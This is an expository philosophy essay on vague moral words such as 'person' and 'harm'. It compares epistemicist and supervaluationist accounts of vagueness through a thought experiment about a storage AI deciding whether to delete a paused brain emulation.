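# Vague value terms and AI: hidden boundary, no boundary, or a matter for human decision?

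## What does it mean for a word like "person" or "harm" to be unsettled?

In the philosophy of language, a word is vague when it is unclear whether it applies to some cases, however much anyone learns about them. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are the standard examples. The words people use to state moral rules seem to be vague too. A grown woman is a person and a brick is not, but few would claim to know the day on which a fertilised egg becomes a person. A rule against killing persons or doing harm is unclear in the same cases as the words it uses, whether a doctor, a court or an AI system has to follow it.

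Philosophers disagree about why such words are unclear. Epistemicism, best known through Timothy Williamson's defense of it, is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. According to the rival view, supervaluationism, a vague word's meaning leaves its boundary open. The choice between these views affects what an AI should do when its instructions contain a vague word, because an AI that doesn't know where the boundary is seems to be in a different position from one whose instructions use a word with no settled boundary.

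### Borderline cases

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to. A borderline case is one where it remains unclear whether the word applies even though we know all the other relevant facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* has an example that shows why the condition about the facts matters. A boy may look neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index from his weight and height, and then consult a weight-for-height chart. Each method decides some cases that looking alone left open. The boy is only a relative borderline case if some method could still decide the matter, and an absolute one if no possible inquiry could. From here on, "borderline case" means an absolute borderline case.

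The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness similarly in a 1902 dictionary entry, but he also gave a cause. He wrote that the uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because the interpreter is ignorant. An epistemicist would disagree, holding that the speaker's habits do fix a boundary and that the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The definition above is neutral on the cause.

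People can also call a case borderline when it has a definite answer. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" may sound unanswerable. The edges of the unclear region are usually unclear too. For example, twilight is borderline between day and night, and nobody can say exactly when twilight starts. Philosophers call this vagueness about which cases are borderline "higher-order vagueness."

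### What else people mean by "vague"

In everyday speech, a vague remark gives too little detail. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) recalls telling a benefits officer at his job that his two children were both over 21. She replied that this was too vague, because some children qualify for cover up to their 26th birthday and she needed their ages. In the philosopher's sense, in which a word is vague if it has borderline cases, his remark was almost perfectly precise. If he had said the children were toddlers, he would have used a word with plenty of borderline cases but told her everything she needed. An AI developer who finds an instruction too vague in the everyday sense can add detail, but this may not remove borderline cases, since the added words may have their own.

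Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young human being. A speaker can say which she meant, and either answer is ordinary English. She cannot settle in the same way whether a seventeen-year-old is a child in the second sense. If she says that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, her listeners will take her to be adapting the word for a special purpose. "Child" is also general, since it covers both boys and girls, but a general term need not have borderline cases. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

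A question can feel much the same whether it is unsettled or you are only missing some facts. The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams distinguishes the two with a pair of cases in *Indeterminate Oughts*. In the first, which he takes from earlier work, you are fairly sure that you promised at a party to vote for Mary in a leadership election, but the party was long ago and a lively one, and you have forgotten something that a recording would supply. In Williams's own variant, you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. You would learn nothing new from a recording.

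Disagreement is harder to distinguish from vagueness because vagueness often produces disagreement. In a borderline case, according to Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness*, there are strong reasons both for and against applying the word. One speaker may be torn between them, or two speakers may each take a side and argue. Derek Parfit suggested that some moral disputes would end if the parties stopped assuming that the act must either be wrong or not be wrong. But people also disagree about cases that neither side regards as borderline. A utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare, may hold that killing one innocent person to save five is clearly right, while someone who accepts an absolute ban on such killing holds that it is clearly wrong. So a lively dispute over whether an act is harmful is only weak evidence that the act is a borderline case of harm.

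### The sorites paradox

Vague words give rise to a paradox that philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets it out as follows:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, then three do not.
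4. And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million do not.
5. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each step looks plausible and the logic is simple, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse, because if we start with a heap of a million grains and remove one at a time, the same reasoning implies that a single grain is a heap.

The recipe needs a series of cases ordered along some dimension that determines whether the word applies, such as number of grains, height or age. Neighbours in the series must differ so little that the word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word must clearly apply at one end and clearly not apply at the other.

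Moral words meet these conditions. Constantinescu borrows a series about blood tests from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Write W(n) for "it is wrong to draw n millilitres of blood from a person for a blood test". Then:

1. W(5,000).
2. For every n greater than 1, if W(n), then W(n − 1).
3. Therefore W(1).

The first premise is beyond dispute, since 5,000 millilitres is roughly all the blood an adult has. The second is only that one millilitre more or less never makes a wrong act acceptable. Applying the second premise 4,999 times leads to the conclusion that drawing a single millilitre is wrong, which would make nearly every blood test wrong.

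The obvious reply is to reject the second premise, which says that every step holds. In ordinary logic, this means accepting that some step fails, so there is a number n such that drawing n millilitres is wrong and drawing n − 1 is not. Epistemicists accept this sharp boundary between right and wrong. Supervaluationists agree that there is such a number but deny that it is true of any particular number that it marks the boundary, which sounds odd and needs some explaining.

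The same kind of series works for "cruel" and "harmful". If a barely perceptible pinprick during an injection is not cruel, a very slightly sharper one is not cruel either, and enough such steps lead to agony. Constantinescu's series for "harmful" uses the age at which someone watches pornography. He notes that the law draws a line at the exact moment someone turns eighteen, though nobody supposes that the harm stops then. A legal line can guide conduct without making "harmful" any less vague.

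Series of this kind are good evidence that words such as "wrong" and "permissible" have borderline cases, and Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, starts from the assumption that moral permissibility does. But as Williams points out, we can't tell from them which part of morality the unclarity comes from. The source is easier to see in a specific rule. A ban on killing innocent persons inherits any vagueness in "killing", "innocent" and "person", and each word can make it unclear in some cases what one ought to do.

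The paradox casts doubt on two principles of standard logic that are easily confused. The law of excluded middle is that for any statement p, either p or not-p, so either these grains make a heap or they do not. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false, so it concerns the truth of what we say about the grains rather than the grains themselves. Epistemicists keep both principles. Supervaluationists keep excluded middle but give up bivalence, so "this is a heap or it is not" is true even where "this is a heap" is neither true nor false. Parfit was ready to doubt even excluded middle in borderline cases.

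### Credence, expected value and two kinds of uncertainty

Theories of choice under uncertainty start from credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the method with a numerical version of an example from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, must choose one of three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without quite curing it, an outcome worth 90. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely, an outcome worth 100, and the other will kill the patient, an outcome worth −100. Jill cannot tell which is which, so her credence that B is the cure is 0.5. The expected value of B is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100)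 = 0, and the same is true of C. Drug A has an expected value of 90, so Jill should prescribe it, although she is certain that one of the other drugs would do better.

Jill's uncertainty is empirical because it concerns a non-moral fact, what a certain drug does. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral principle or theory is correct. Someone may know everything about an animal's nervous system and behaviour and still have a credence of only 0.49 that its suffering counts morally. Some philosophers think this person should calculate expected value over moral principles, as Jill does over drugs. Others, including Williams, hold that moral uncertainty should have no influence on what the person ought to do. Which kind of uncertainty a borderline case involves, if either, therefore makes a practical difference.

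### The paused emulation

People often follow vague instructions. Soames imagines a father who tells his teenage daughter Susan never to accept a ride from a stranger. A few days later, an old lady offers her a lift. Susan has never spoken to the lady but has nodded to her several times around town, so the lady is a borderline case of a stranger. It is unsettled whether Susan would obey the literal instruction if she got in. She still has to decide what to do, and she bases her decision on what her father was worried about.

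The following invented case puts an AI system in a position like Susan's to compare the different theories on the same question. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose an AI system manages storage for a data centre under the rule "do not destroy a person". One of the files it may delete is an emulation of a human brain, which *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines as a computer model built to reproduce the brain's parts and their interactions at a chosen level of biophysical detail. This emulation is paused, and parts of the brain are missing from it. If run, it would recall some of the original human's past and manage a simple conversation. No other copy exists.

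Nobody has such a file today. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that a company claims to have connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both estimate a likely wait of a few decades for a human brain.

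Deleting the file saves 10 units. Destroying a person costs 100. Keeping the file is worth 0.

| | If the emulation is a person | If it is not a person |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 |
| Keep the file | 0 | 0 |

Giving the rule a finite weight is a simplification. Someone who reads the rule as an absolute ban would refuse to weigh a person against any amount of storage.

The AI knows every physical and functional fact about the file, including what it contains, how it was made, and what it would do if somebody ran it. Some philosophers think that whether such a thing could be conscious is a further fact. The example assumes that no such question remains open, since otherwise the case would involve an ordinary missing fact as well as a vague word.

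What remains unclear is whether "person" applies. A precisification is one admissible way of making a vague word fully precise, where "admissible" means that it respects all the clear cases. Suppose that "person" has four. Each counts every living human being and excludes bricks and empty disks, and they differ over emulations:

- No emulation is a person.
- An emulation is a person if it is complete, even while it is paused.
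- An emulation is a person if it is running, even if it is incomplete.
- An emulation is a person if it would remember and converse when run, even if it is incomplete and paused.

Only the last of these counts the file as a person. A real word would have far more than four precisifications, and the boundaries of those would themselves be vague. One in four is only a count of possible meanings, and treating it as a credence of 0.25 that the file is a person would require a further argument.

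The AI could respond in three ways. The first is to treat the case as empirical uncertainty. The AI would assume that the word has a boundary in an unknown place, form a credence that the emulation falls inside it, and compare expected values as Jill does. This response fits epistemicism best. It looks strange if there is no boundary, because, as Williams observes, it is odd to wonder about something or gather evidence on it when you know that there is no fact of the matter.

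The AI could instead treat the case as moral uncertainty. It would then be unsure which moral principle is correct, for example one that protects only living human beings or one that also protects a stored mind that somebody could run. It would assign a credence to each principle.

Or the AI could treat the boundary as something for people to decide. Courts and officials do this when they apply a statute to a borderline case, and Soames argues that they sometimes make new law in doing so, even when they describe themselves as interpreting existing law. The AI would then need a decision from someone with the authority to make it, because there would be no hidden answer to estimate. Until then, it would still have to keep the file or delete it.

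## How could a word have a sharp boundary that nobody can know?

If epistemicists are right, the paused emulation either is a person or is not. Deleting it is therefore worth either −90 or 10, and the AI cannot know which. In his book *Vagueness* (1994), Williamson argued that anyone who denies that a borderline statement is true or false ends up in a contradiction, and he offered an explanation of why nobody can find out which. In *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997), he adds that his view keeps both classical logic and the everyday principles about truth, which have worked well in other fields.

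### The argument for bivalence

The argument needs two principles, which Dorr (2005) states roughly as follows in *Williamson on Epistemicism*. If an utterance says that P, it is true if and only if P, and false if and only if not P. Now suppose somebody points at the file and says "This is a person".

1. Assume that the utterance is neither true nor false.
2. If the file were a person, the utterance would be true. It is not true, so the file is not a person.
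3. If the file were not a person, the utterance would be false. It is not false, so it is not the case that the file is not a person.
4. So the file is not a person, and it is not the case that it is not a person. This is a contradiction.

The same steps work for any statement, whether or not it is about emulations. They show only that nobody can consistently deny bivalence for a particular statement. In classical logic, bivalence itself follows from this. Intuitionists, who use a weaker logic, do not accept that inference, so they can decline to assert bivalence without denying it.

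The argument also limits how one can define a borderline case. Suppose a borderline case of "red" were defined as one where neither "That is red" nor "That is not red" is true. Wright (1995) points out in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that an epistemicist could then conclude that there are no borderline cases and so no vague words. Williamson instead defines borderline cases by what people cannot know.

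Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'the Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, reply on behalf of people who think some statements have a third value between truth and falsity. Step 2 assumes that if the file is a person, then "This is a person" is true. If the statement has the middle value, it is simply false that the statement is true, so the assumption leads from a claim with the middle value to a false one. Someone who believes in a middle value can accept the converse, that if a statement is true then things are as it says, but that is not enough for the proof.

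They also point out that "not" can work in more than one way. If "not P" counts as true whenever P is anything other than true, then for every statement, either it or its negation is true, even with three truth values. The contradiction never arises in such a logic, even though it is not bivalent in the usual sense.

So the proof doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that a critic has to give something up, usually the idea that "the file is a person" and "it is true that the file is a person" are equivalent. That idea is hard to reject, and Williamson counts keeping it as one of his view's main advantages.

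Dorr thinks the question about utterances is a distraction. Either the file is a person or it isn't, and we know neither that it is nor that it isn't. So there seems to be something we don't know, whatever we say about truth. This argument needs only excluded middle, which supervaluationists accept too. In an earlier paper, *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (2003), Dorr questions whether this is really ignorance by comparing two questions we are reluctant to answer. We hesitate over whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because we lack information. We also hesitate over whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but it is natural to think that someone who knew all the relevant facts would hesitate too.

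### Margins for error

An epistemicist has to explain why nobody can know where the boundary is. Williamson starts from the claim that inexact knowledge requires a margin for error. If you look around a stadium and guess that it holds exactly 20,000 people, you may be right, but only by luck, since you would have made the same guess if there had been 19,990. So you don't know that there are exactly 20,000. You can still know that there are more than 5,000, because a small mistake in your estimate would not make that belief false.

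This principle does not yet cover vague words. If 100 grains can make a heap, that is necessarily true, so the belief that they can is not false in any similar situation. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson deals with this problem by distinguishing two ways "Jack is bald" could have been false. Jack could have had more hair. Or he could have had the same hair, while English speakers used "bald" very slightly differently, so that the word stood for a more demanding property, which Williamson writes as "bald*". Speakers would not notice the difference.

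Semantic plasticity, a name that Williamson credits to John Hawthorne, is the tendency of a word's extension to shift with small changes in use. Suppose the smallest heap has 4,200 grains, but slight changes in how people talk could have put the boundary anywhere from 4,150 to 4,250. Someone who believes that 4,230 grains make a heap is right. But if the boundary had been at 4,240, she would have said the same thing just as confidently and been wrong. She can know that 4,300 grains make a heap and that 4,100 do not, but between 4,150 and 4,250 even a correct answer is too lucky to be knowledge.

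Williamson claims that his explanation also predicts higher-order vagueness. In the example, nobody could know that the unclear region begins at exactly 4,150 grains, because where it begins depends on how easily usage could have changed, and people know that only roughly.

The same goes for the emulation. Suppose "person" in fact applies to anything that would remember and converse when run, and the AI correctly guesses that the file is a person. If people had talked a little differently about sleep or coma, "person" might have applied only to things that are running. The AI would then have made the same guess and been wrong.

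Some philosophers find this explanation unconvincing, and not only opponents of sharp boundaries. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, concludes that it does not explain our ignorance and rests on a controversial assumption that Williamson does not justify. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of their paper that boundaries are sharp and still find Williamson's account of our ignorance unsatisfactory. They focus on the principle that you know something only if the sentence you would use to express it could not easily have expressed a falsehood. One can doubt this principle, because it is not clear why my knowledge about heaps should depend on what the word "heap" might have meant.

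Pelletier and Stainton raise a different problem. If meanings can shift without anyone noticing, a word might change its meaning in the few milliseconds between an argument's premises and its conclusion. An epistemicist who defends classical logic could not then tell whether any particular argument was valid.

Dorr asks whether we really have no way of forming beliefs that tracks usage, so that a belief would change whenever the meaning did. A belief formed that way would not be lucky. An ordinary speaker probably has no such method, because she hears only a tiny part of what other people say. It is less obvious that an AI trained on a large share of everything people have written lacks one.

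### What puts the line where it is

Williamson assumes that a word's meaning depends on how people use it, but he does not think anyone can calculate the meaning from the use. In *Vagueness* he denies that the boundary falls where a majority of speakers would put it, or where they stop being unanimous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compares the problem to long-term weather forecasting. Just as a butterfly in Tokyo may set off a tornado in Kansas, a few conversations may move the boundary of "child" by a day.

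Most people first object that speakers don't use a word consistently or widely enough to fix a precise boundary. They have said nothing about most borderline cases, and they disagree or hesitate over the rest. According to the encyclopedia, many commentators admit that a vague word could logically have a sharp boundary but think it would be a miracle if one did.

Domosławski (2022), in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*, a doctoral thesis on epistemicism, turns the objection against supervaluationists. They believe that usage can separate the set of admissible precisifications from every other meaning. If so, usage has already drawn one sharp line, and it is hard to see why it couldn't draw another. Supervaluationists can answer that the edge of the set is also vague, but this leads to further problems. Domosławski's reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how usage could draw either line.

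Williamson suggests that a tie in usage would still leave a definite answer, because a statement that fails to be true is false. If usage counted equally for and against calling the file a person, nothing would make "this is a person" true, so it would be false.

This would make an AI's permission to delete the file depend, oddly, on which word the rule's author happened to choose. By default, the file would fall outside "person", so the rule against destroying persons would permit the AI to delete it. But if the rule were "delete only mere data", and usage of "mere data" were just as balanced, the file would fall outside that phrase too. The AI would then have to keep it, even though the two rules sound like the same policy.

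Dorr doubts that the default can break every tie. He mentions the number *i*, which mathematicians define as a square root of −1. Its negative, −*i*, is also a square root of −1, and swapping the two throughout mathematics would leave every theorem true. If "*i*" refers to just one of them, neither usage nor a default of falsehood explains which.

### Naturalness

David Lewis proposed in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that what a word refers to depends on how natural the candidate meanings are, as well as on how people use the word. Everything people have ever called green has been both green and "green if examined before the year 2100 and blue otherwise", so past usage fits both properties equally well. Yet nobody thinks the word means the second one. Lewis's explanation is that green is more natural, because green things resemble each other, whereas things with the second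 property have little in common. On his view, a word refers to the candidate with the best combination of fit with usage and naturalness, so a candidate that fits slightly worse can still be the meaning if it is much more natural. This could be why "fish" did not apply to whales even when most people called whales fish.

Williams (2005) develops a broader view of this kind in *The Inscrutability of Reference*. On this view, the best semantic theory of a language determines what its words mean, and naturalness can be part of what makes one theory better than another.

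All four precisifications of "person" respect the clear cases, so suppose that they fit usage about equally well. Suppose also that one of them is far more natural than the others, because the capacity to remember and converse is a deep division among things that process information, while being switched on is a superficial one. On this view, the file is then a person, even if most people would hesitate to say so.

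But this is of limited help to the epistemicist. If one candidate is much more natural than the others, small changes in usage will not move the boundary, and Williamson's explanation of why we can't know it no longer works. We might even discover the boundary, as chemists discovered what gold is. The file would then never have been a borderline case, since some inquiry could have settled the question. Some critics of epistemicism think that moral words in particular have stable meanings of this kind.

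If all four candidates are instead equally natural, naturalness can't determine which one the word means. Lewis thought this was normal for vague words, and regarded vagueness as something like ambiguity between many similar precise meanings. *Vague, So Untrue* takes the more extreme position that vague words almost never have unique meanings, so sentences containing them are almost never true or false, even "Zero piled stones are a heap". An epistemicist who thinks the candidates are tied has to explain how "person" can have one boundary anyway.

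### Boundaries that nothing selects

One answer is that nothing else has to settle where the boundary falls. Kearns and Magidor have argued that the meanings of words may not depend entirely on other facts. As *Semantic supervenience* (2021) explains, their argument adapts one about consciousness. Some philosophers think we can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious, and conclude that consciousness goes beyond the physical facts. Similarly, we might imagine a world in which everyone says and does exactly what they do here, but "person" applies to slightly different things. If such a world is possible, usage and naturalness together do not determine what "person" refers to.

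Magidor and Wylie Breckenridge defended a related idea called arbitrary reference. When a mathematician writes "let *n* be an arbitrary number", they argue, "*n*" refers to one particular number, though nobody can know which. If "person" works like this, it refers to one of the four candidates, and there is no reason why it is that one. This would explain our ignorance, because nothing we could investigate would favour one candidate over another. Accepting this idea means giving up the common view that two worlds alike in every other respect must be alike in what their words mean. *Semantic supervenience* defends that view and answers their argument.

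Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, gives a different explanation of why nobody can know the boundary. In *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), he argues that borderline statements are true or false but have no truth-makers, so there is nothing for anyone to detect. A truth-maker is whatever in the world makes a statement true. For example, the fact that there are three cups on the table makes "there are at least two cups on the table" true.

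Sorensen discusses a puzzle that makes it more plausible that a statement could be true without anything making it true. Two sentences are written on a board, and each says only that the other is not true. They can't both be true, because then each would be false. They can't both be untrue, because then each would be true. So if classical logic applies, exactly one of them is true, but they are symmetrical, so nothing could make it one rather than the other. Critics can respond that this is a reason to doubt that classical logic applies to such sentences, and they can say the same about borderline cases.

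All of these views make the boundary look arbitrary, and some people think that is reason enough to reject them. Suppose "person" has a sharp boundary that depends on how much of a brain is missing. Then two emulations could differ by a single synapse, and yet deleting one could count as 100 units worse than deleting the other. It is hard to believe that one synapse could make that much difference. An epistemicist can reply that languages grow without a plan, so we should not expect the boundaries of words to fall anywhere sensible. She can add that the 100 units come from a rule that uses the word "person", and that the word's boundary may not match anything important. I think both points are reasonable, but the second makes it less clear why the AI should care where the boundary is.

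A related objection is that we can't seem to take any particular boundary seriously. The encyclopedia cites Hartry Field's claim that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold of being old. If this is right, perhaps anyone who understands "old" already knows that it has no threshold. The epistemicist can reply that we may doubt each candidate boundary and still believe there is one, just as you may be confident that each lottery ticket will lose without being confident that no ticket will win.

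### Could an AI find the line?

Williamson claims only that humans cannot know the boundary. In *Vagueness*, he allows that a being with much greater cognitive powers might know whether a borderline thin person is thin. In *The End of Vagueness*, Kerr and Scharp (2022) argue that humans could acquire this knowledge with the help of AI. They interpret "cannot know" as a limit of current technology, like the claim that humans cannot travel to another solar system, so what is impossible today may become possible later.

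They find four obstacles to knowledge in Williamson's book and answer each of them:

| Williamson's obstacle | Kerr and Scharp's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can survey all the ways people use a word. | Companies already collect vast records of what people say, and machine learning can process them. |
| Slightly different usage would have moved the boundary. | Only large changes in how people reason with a word would change its meaning. |
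| Nobody knows how usage determines meaning. | Linguists' theories already show how, though imperfectly. |
| People often use words mistakenly. | Mistakes about particular objects are not part of the usage that determines meaning. |

Most of these answers depend on a claim about linguistics. Williamson thinks that a huge number of individual uses help determine what a word means. Kerr and Scharp reply that linguists test theories of meaning against a much narrower set of facts, mainly speakers' judgments about which sentences contradict each other, mean the same or follow from one another. For instance, English speakers accept that "He buttered the bread in the kitchen" follows from "He buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight." Judgments like this stay the same even when somebody mistakes a window for a door.

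Kerr and Scharp then imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app tells you that it is lavender. They say that no such app exists, but argue that it is technologically possible. If data on usage could slightly reduce the vagueness of even one word, they say, strict epistemicism would be false, because the boundary would be knowable. A committed epistemicist could respond that the technology had ended vagueness. Kerr and Scharp prefer to say that vagueness remains but can shrink. They call the resulting view technological epistemicism: vagueness is ignorance of the boundaries of our words, and technology can overcome it. They do not claim to know that this view is true, and they suspect that only some vagueness is ignorance.

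The evidence Kerr and Scharp describe seems unlikely to locate a boundary. Speakers agree that nothing is both mauve all over and green all over, and that whatever is mauve has a colour. These judgments are consistent with many different boundaries between mauve and lavender. Kerr and Scharp consider a version of this objection and reply that semantic theories do assign definite extensions to words. But a theory can assign "mauve" the set of mauve things without settling whether a borderline wall is in that set.

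A trained classifier would give an answer about the wall, since it has to put its line somewhere, but it would be hard to know whether that line is correct. Two classifiers could agree about every clear case and draw different lines, and checking them against the majority of speakers would not help if, as Williamson says, the majority can be wrong. Kerr and Scharp describe a plant that experts cannot classify, even though they know its genetics, until a trained algorithm identifies it as an orchid. But Kerr and Scharp stipulate that the plant is an orchid. The paused emulation is hard because we can't assume an answer like that.

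In Dorr's simplified version of an argument by Williamson, cooperative speakers who know everything are each told to say "yes" if and only if a certain pile is a heap. If they all obey, either all of them say "yes" or none do, so it seems there must be an answer. Dorr objects that if the pile is a borderline heap, it is also unclear what would count as obeying. One speaker might say "yes" and another stay silent, and neither would clearly have disobeyed. Agreement between AI systems would also be weak evidence that there is an answer, since they might agree because they learned from the same data.

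On the rival versions of epistemicism, either "person" refers to one candidate arbitrarily or nothing makes the borderline statement true. If either is right, even a complete record of every conversation in history would not reveal the boundary. Kerr and Scharp's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to Williamson, who thinks that usage determines the boundary, than to Sorensen or a defender of arbitrary reference.

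Even if an AI found the boundary, Kerr and Scharp think that people would probably not believe its answer unless it could explain that answer in terms they understood. They compare this to a hospital whose algorithm decides that one patient will receive treatment and another will not. The second patient's family will want to know the reason for this decision, and it won't satisfy them to hear that an algorithm made it or that the algorithm makes good decisions overall. On many accounts knowledge requires belief, so people who didn't believe the AI's answer would still not know where the boundary is.

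The paper suggests that existing methods could provide such explanations. One of them, SHAP, estimates how much each feature of a case contributed to a classifier's output. For a plant, it might show that the narrow leaves mattered most. This would explain why the system gave its answer, but not why the answer is right. If the storage system reported that the emulation is not a person, mainly because it is paused, its operators could still ask why being paused should make the difference.

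## What would it mean for there to be no fact about the boundary?

Supervaluationists think the storage system has no hidden boundary. On their view, the way people use "person" rules out some boundaries and allows several others, and nothing else picks out one of those. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), the classic statement of the theory, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose the only rules for "nice" are that every number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. Someone who wonders whether 14 is nice is not missing any information, because the two rules are the word's whole meaning and they do not cover 14.

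An epistemicist who accepts Williamson's way of breaking ties would say that 14 is not nice, because nothing makes "14 is nice" true. But somebody could add a rule that includes 14, or one that excludes it, without contradicting either existing rule. Fine thinks that making a word more precise should never make a true statement false or a false one true, so he concludes that "14 is nice" is currently neither true nor false.

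### Truth on every precisification

On Fine's theory, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (Dinis 2017) reports that Rosanna Keefe, who defended the theory in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), also identifies truth with truth on all admissible precisifications. In Fine's words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". For example, a seven-foot man is tall wherever exactly we set the minimum height, so we can call him tall without choosing a minimum.

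Here is what the theory implies for the paused emulation, with short names for the four precisifications of "person":

| Precisification | "The file is a person" | "The file is not a person" | "The file is a person or it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: no emulation is a person | False | True | True |
| Completeness: an emulation must be complete | False | True | True |
| Activity: an emulation must be running | False | True | True |
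| Capacity: an emulation must be able to remember and converse when run | True | False | True |
| **Overall** | **Unsettled** | **Unsettled** | **True** |

On each precisification, one half of "the file is a person or it is not" is true, so the whole statement is true on all four. Neither half is true on all four, so neither half is true. This is how supervaluationists keep excluded middle while giving up bivalence. "The file is not a person" is unsettled even though three of the four precisifications exclude the file, and it would still be unsettled if 99 out of 100 did.

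Philosophers disagree about what a precisification is. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, describes one view on which we speak many precise languages at once, which share their words but differ slightly in what the words apply to. On another view, we speak a single language with many precise interpretations. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore doubt that precise languages can teach us anything about a vague one. It seems to be part of the meaning of "small" that it has borderline cases, and any precise substitute would lack them. Varzi replies that if English is a cluster of precise languages, anyone who examines one of them is examining part of English. Fine answers that the ways of making an expression more precise are already part of its meaning. He compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid over one another, and a vague sentence to an unfinished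 picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it.

### Connections between borderline statements

Fine argues that we can't treat "unsettled" as a third truth value and calculate with it. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is still unsettled. So joining two unsettled statements with "and" sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes an unsettled one, and the truth values of the parts don't determine which. The result depends on how we can make the words precise. Wherever we draw the line between pink and red, the blob will be on only one side of it, so the statement that it is both is false.

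Fine calls such links penumbral connections, because borderline cases lie in the penumbra, or half-shadow, of a word. Some hold within a single word, as when Herbert counts as bald only if a man with fewer hairs does too. Others hold between words. For example, if ceremonies count as games, so do rituals. A precisification is admissible only if it preserves all these connections.

This gives supervaluationists a better answer to the earlier problem, in which the rules "do not destroy a person" and "delete only mere data" gave opposite results when usage was tied. They can say that a stored file is mere data if and only if it is not a person, so the boundaries of the two terms move together. On the capacity precisification, the AI must keep the file under either rule, and on the other three it may delete the file under either rule. Whether deletion is permissible is therefore unsettled under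 both rules.

We also have to interpret a vague word the same way throughout a sentence. If we could apply the activity precisification to the first half of "the file is a person or it is not a person" and the capacity precisification to the second, both halves would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ambiguous words allow mixed readings, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", but that vague words do not readily allow them.

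### A smallest heap, but no particular one

Supervaluationists solve the sorites paradox in the same way. Suppose the admissible precisifications of "heap" each set the smallest heap at a different number of grains, covering every number from 4,150 to 4,250. There is a smallest heap on every precisification, so "there is a smallest heap" is true, and the premise that one grain never makes a difference is false. But "the smallest heap has 4,200 grains" is true on only one precisification, and the same goes for every other number in the range, so no statement of the smallest heap's exact size is true.

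Fine suggests two reasons why the false premise looks true. The first is that any particular number would seem arbitrary, but this has nothing to do with vagueness, since the number of the straw that breaks the camel's back would seem arbitrary too. The second is that each way of making the vague term precise makes the premise false at a different number, so we can never point to a definite counterexample.

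Many people find this hard to accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a supervaluationist announces that every human being has a last day of childhood, then adds that she doesn't mean there is a sharp threshold. Critics make a similar complaint about "or", which Varzi, citing Jamie Tappenden, calls the objection from upper-case letters. If "either P or Q" is true, the critic insists, then EITHER P OR Q must be true.

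Fine replies that the critic uses "true" in two senses. If "true" means true on a single precisification, a true "or" statement always has a true half, but every statement is true or false. If it means true on all precisifications, some statements are neither true nor false, but a true "or" statement may have no true half. Fine compares this to an ambiguous sentence. Suppose John has gone fishing by the river. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, but each half is true on only one reading.

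Michael Tye objects that a sentence is not already true just because it would be true however we disambiguated it. His objection seems stronger for ambiguity than for vagueness. A speaker who says "bank" normally has one kind of bank in mind, so we should find out which before we assess what she said. But waiting for her to disambiguate "heap" would be pointless, because she usually has no exact number of grains in mind.

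These complaints rest on truth-functionality, the principle that the truth value of a compound statement depends only on the truth values of its parts. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, which Dinis describes, keeps this principle. In that logic, "the file is a person or it is not" is unsettled because both halves are, but so is "the file is a person and it is not", which ought to be plainly false. Such theories also have trouble accounting for hedging. Someone may hesitate to call a man tall or to call him average in height, yet confidently say that he is one or the other. Giving up truth-functionality seems better than giving up these judgments.

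### Adding "determinately"

Supervaluationism preserves classical logic as long as the language has no word for being borderline. Fine adds the word "definitely" (here "determinately"), which lets us say that a case is borderline. "Determinately P" is true if P is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. A borderline case of a word is one where the word neither determinately applies nor determinately fails to apply. Because "the file is a person" is unsettled, "the file is not determinately a person" is true.

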